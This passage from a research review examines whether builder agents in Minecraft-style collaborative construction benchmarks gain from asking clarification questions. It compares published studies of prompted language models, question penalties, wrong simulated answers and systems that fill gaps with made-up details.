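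The researchers suggest that wrong hints did little harm because the first attempt was usually wrong anyway, while accurate hints could confuse a builder that had misunderstood the instruction. That may be so, but if near-random hints help more than accurate ones, much of the gain must come from something other than the information in them, possibly the extra attempt or the changed training. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a builder gains from an architect's answer.

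### Builders made by prompting a language model

A year later, *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* replaced the trained builder with general language models not specially trained for the game. The prompt described the grid and the compass directions, and the model output a list of coordinates and colours. On the language part of IGLU's building test, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 37.6% and GPT-3.5 had 34.4%, compared with 27.1% for IGLU's baseline. The best open model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, had 23.9%.

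GPT-4's reply could also include a question. When told to "place a block on the ground", it asked what colour the block should be and where to put it. After the tester replied "red", it placed a red block. This exchange is an illustration, and the study does not measure whether questions led to better structures.

GPT-4 also played the architect in the study. It gave accurate instructions for simple structures. For a more complex structure, it revised its instruction repeatedly as the builder responded before arriving at a suitable one.

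These scores are from early 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) gave 500 IGLU tasks to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model reached a block F1 of 0.723 when it wrote full coordinates. When it chose only the horizontal position and a program calculated the height from the blocks already in that column, F1 rose to 0.798.

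The contest's winner scored 0.254, but on a very different test. GPT-4o-mini read the grid as text and did not have to move around in it. Whitten and colleagues also left out tasks with floating blocks, because their method assumes that every block rests on the ground or on another block. Still, interpreting the instruction is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2022. The IGLU tasks in this experiment did not allow questions.

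Some recent projects deliberately keep the builder silent, as it was in 2021. The prompt for the language-model builder in *MineCEraft* (2026), a Minecraft construction benchmark, includes "Do NOT ask any questions" and an instruction to start building immediately.

### The same builder with and without questions

The clearest evidence that asking improves building comes from Build What I Mean, a benchmark that *When Contextual Inference Fails* introduced in 2026. In each round, the builder may ask one question before it builds, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, answers as the architect. The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question.

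Two simulated speakers give the instructions, and three fifths of the instructions leave out a colour or a number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the blocks placed just before. This inference is always right for the speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but for Literal Lisa it is wrong in 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions in each set of 20. A builder that never asks questions and always makes the natural inference can therefore get 32 of 40 structures right, or 80%.

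Whitten and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o-mini for this benchmark and then removed one component at a time. The system built 94.6% of the structures correctly when it could ask questions and 76.7% when it could not, which is close to the 80% that perfect inference would give without questions. Everything else in the builder stayed the same, so the 17.9-percentage-point difference measures the effect of asking.

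The points deducted for questions can also be calculated from the published score. In 160 rounds with 94.6% correct structures, a builder earns about 1,427 points before deductions. The reported score was 947, so the builder must have lost 480 points by asking 96 questions. That is exactly three fifths of the number of rounds, which suggests that it asked about every incomplete instruction, whoever the speaker was.

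| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct structures out of 160 | 151 | 123 |
| Questions asked | 96 | 0 |
| Points for the structures | 1,427 | 854 |
| Points after paying for the questions | 947 | 854 |

The question counts and the points without questions are calculated from the published accuracies and scores. The builder asked about 3.4 questions for every additional correct structure. Most of the points it gained by asking were deducted for questions it did not need, because it would have guessed right without them.

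Whether asking questions was worthwhile depends on the penalty for each one. With a penalty of 5 points per question, the builder finished 93 points ahead of one that asked nothing. With a penalty of 6 points, asking 96 questions would have left it slightly behind.

#### Wrong answers

A question helps only if the answer is right. In the 12 full runs of Whitten and colleagues' system, the builder got 104 of 1,920 structures wrong. In 57 of these cases, the simulated architect had given it the wrong colour.

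The wording of the question affected the answers. The architect received the target as a list of coordinates and did not see the original instruction. When the builder asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", the answer was wrong 23% of the time, because the architect couldn't tell which stack the builder meant. Whitten and colleagues then had the builder name the stack's colour so that the architect could count blocks of that colour.

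Unreliable answers also change when a builder should ask. Let p be the probability that a guess is right and a the probability that a build is right after an answer. Guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average and asking earns 20a − 15, so asking is better when

p < a − 0.25

If answers always lead to a correct build, the builder should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. If wrong answers still cause 23% of builds to fail, that threshold drops to 52%. A human architect who knows what the instruction was about would probably give fewer wrong answers.

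#### How far the result carries over

The gain of 17.9 points comes from a benchmark designed to make questions useful. Every incomplete instruction lacks a colour or number, which one short answer can supply. Second workers marked about 13% of the instructions in IGLU's single-turn dataset as ambiguous, whereas 60% of the instructions in this benchmark are incomplete. If those labels are right and a builder asks only about the ambiguous instructions, questions can correct at most about 13% of its builds. The actual gain would be smaller because some guesses would have been right and some answers would not be enough.

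### Models that asked too much or too little

*When Contextual Inference Fails* tested three general models from 2025 on the same game, without a specially built system around them. Each session had 20 instructions from Pia and 20 from Lisa. The model saw the correct structure after every round, so it could learn that Lisa's omissions were less predictable. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

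| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

The two models that asked questions built more structures correctly. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment by Whitten and colleagues because the models also differ in other ways. Gemini lost so many points for asking questions that it finished with fewer points than GPT-5.1, which almost never asked.

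A builder that trusted Pia and asked Lisa about all 12 of her incomplete instructions could earn up to 340 points. None of the models came close to following that strategy. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction, and Claude asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia.

At least one model's confidence did vary with the speaker. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, the largest difference among the three models. Yet it never asked Lisa for the missing detail when it could. A builder may therefore have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and still need a separate rule for when to ask a question.

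People behaved more sensibly, even though they got no replies. Half of the participants asked at least one question, and those who did asked in 37% of their rounds with Lisa and 28% of their rounds with Pia.

Asking also did not guarantee a correct structure, since Gemini asked about almost every missing detail and still got about 6 of 40 structures wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* describes the simulated answers as consistently correct, which would mean that Gemini failed to use some of them. But Whitten and colleagues found wrong answers from the same answering model, so some of the answers Gemini received may also have been wrong.

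### Waiting for the answer

A program can notice that a detail is missing, ask about it, and build anyway. *COCORELI* (Bhar, Naim and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure in a construction game with screws, washers, bridges and other parts, where the builder cannot undo a mistake.

Their system turns each instruction into a form with a blank for every required detail, such as the colour and the location. While any blank remains, the program cannot place the part and has to ask. The table shows, in per cent, the results for incomplete instructions about two parts. The first two systems could not ask questions.

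| System | Noticed the gap | Asked | Made up a colour | Made up a location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 54.5 | | 45.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 53.5 | | 46.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B, with the task split into steps | 98.5 | 98.5 | 44.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1, alternating reasoning and actions | 96.5 | 96.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| COCORELI, using Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

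The problem is clearest in the Llama 3 70B system, which asked a question about nearly every incomplete instruction but made up a location for 78% of them. COCORELI made up nothing, although it used a much smaller model.

Bhar and colleagues argue that a builder needs such a block on acting because a program can detect a gap in its instructions and still act. Their own figures weaken this argument somewhat, since GPT-4.1 made up a colour or location in at most 3% of cases when it alternated between reasoning and actions, without any enforced block. The systems also used different models and prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. A form can catch only the gaps its designers thought of. It has a blank for a missing colour, but "the rightmost purple block" would fill its blank even when two blocks fit the description.

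Human builders often act before they ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* reports 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?", in 100 games from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The language models in the study did not ask for confirmation in this way. Building first is reasonable in Minecraft because an architect can judge a finished row faster than a description of one.

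Building without asking can also go wrong. In one game, an architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the human builder went ahead but later had to rebuild much of the structure. Given the same point in the game, a language model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular line. That question might have prevented the rebuilding, but the study did not continue the game from there or measure how useful any question was. Build What I Mean can't show whether asking during the build helps either, because its builders may ask only before they build.
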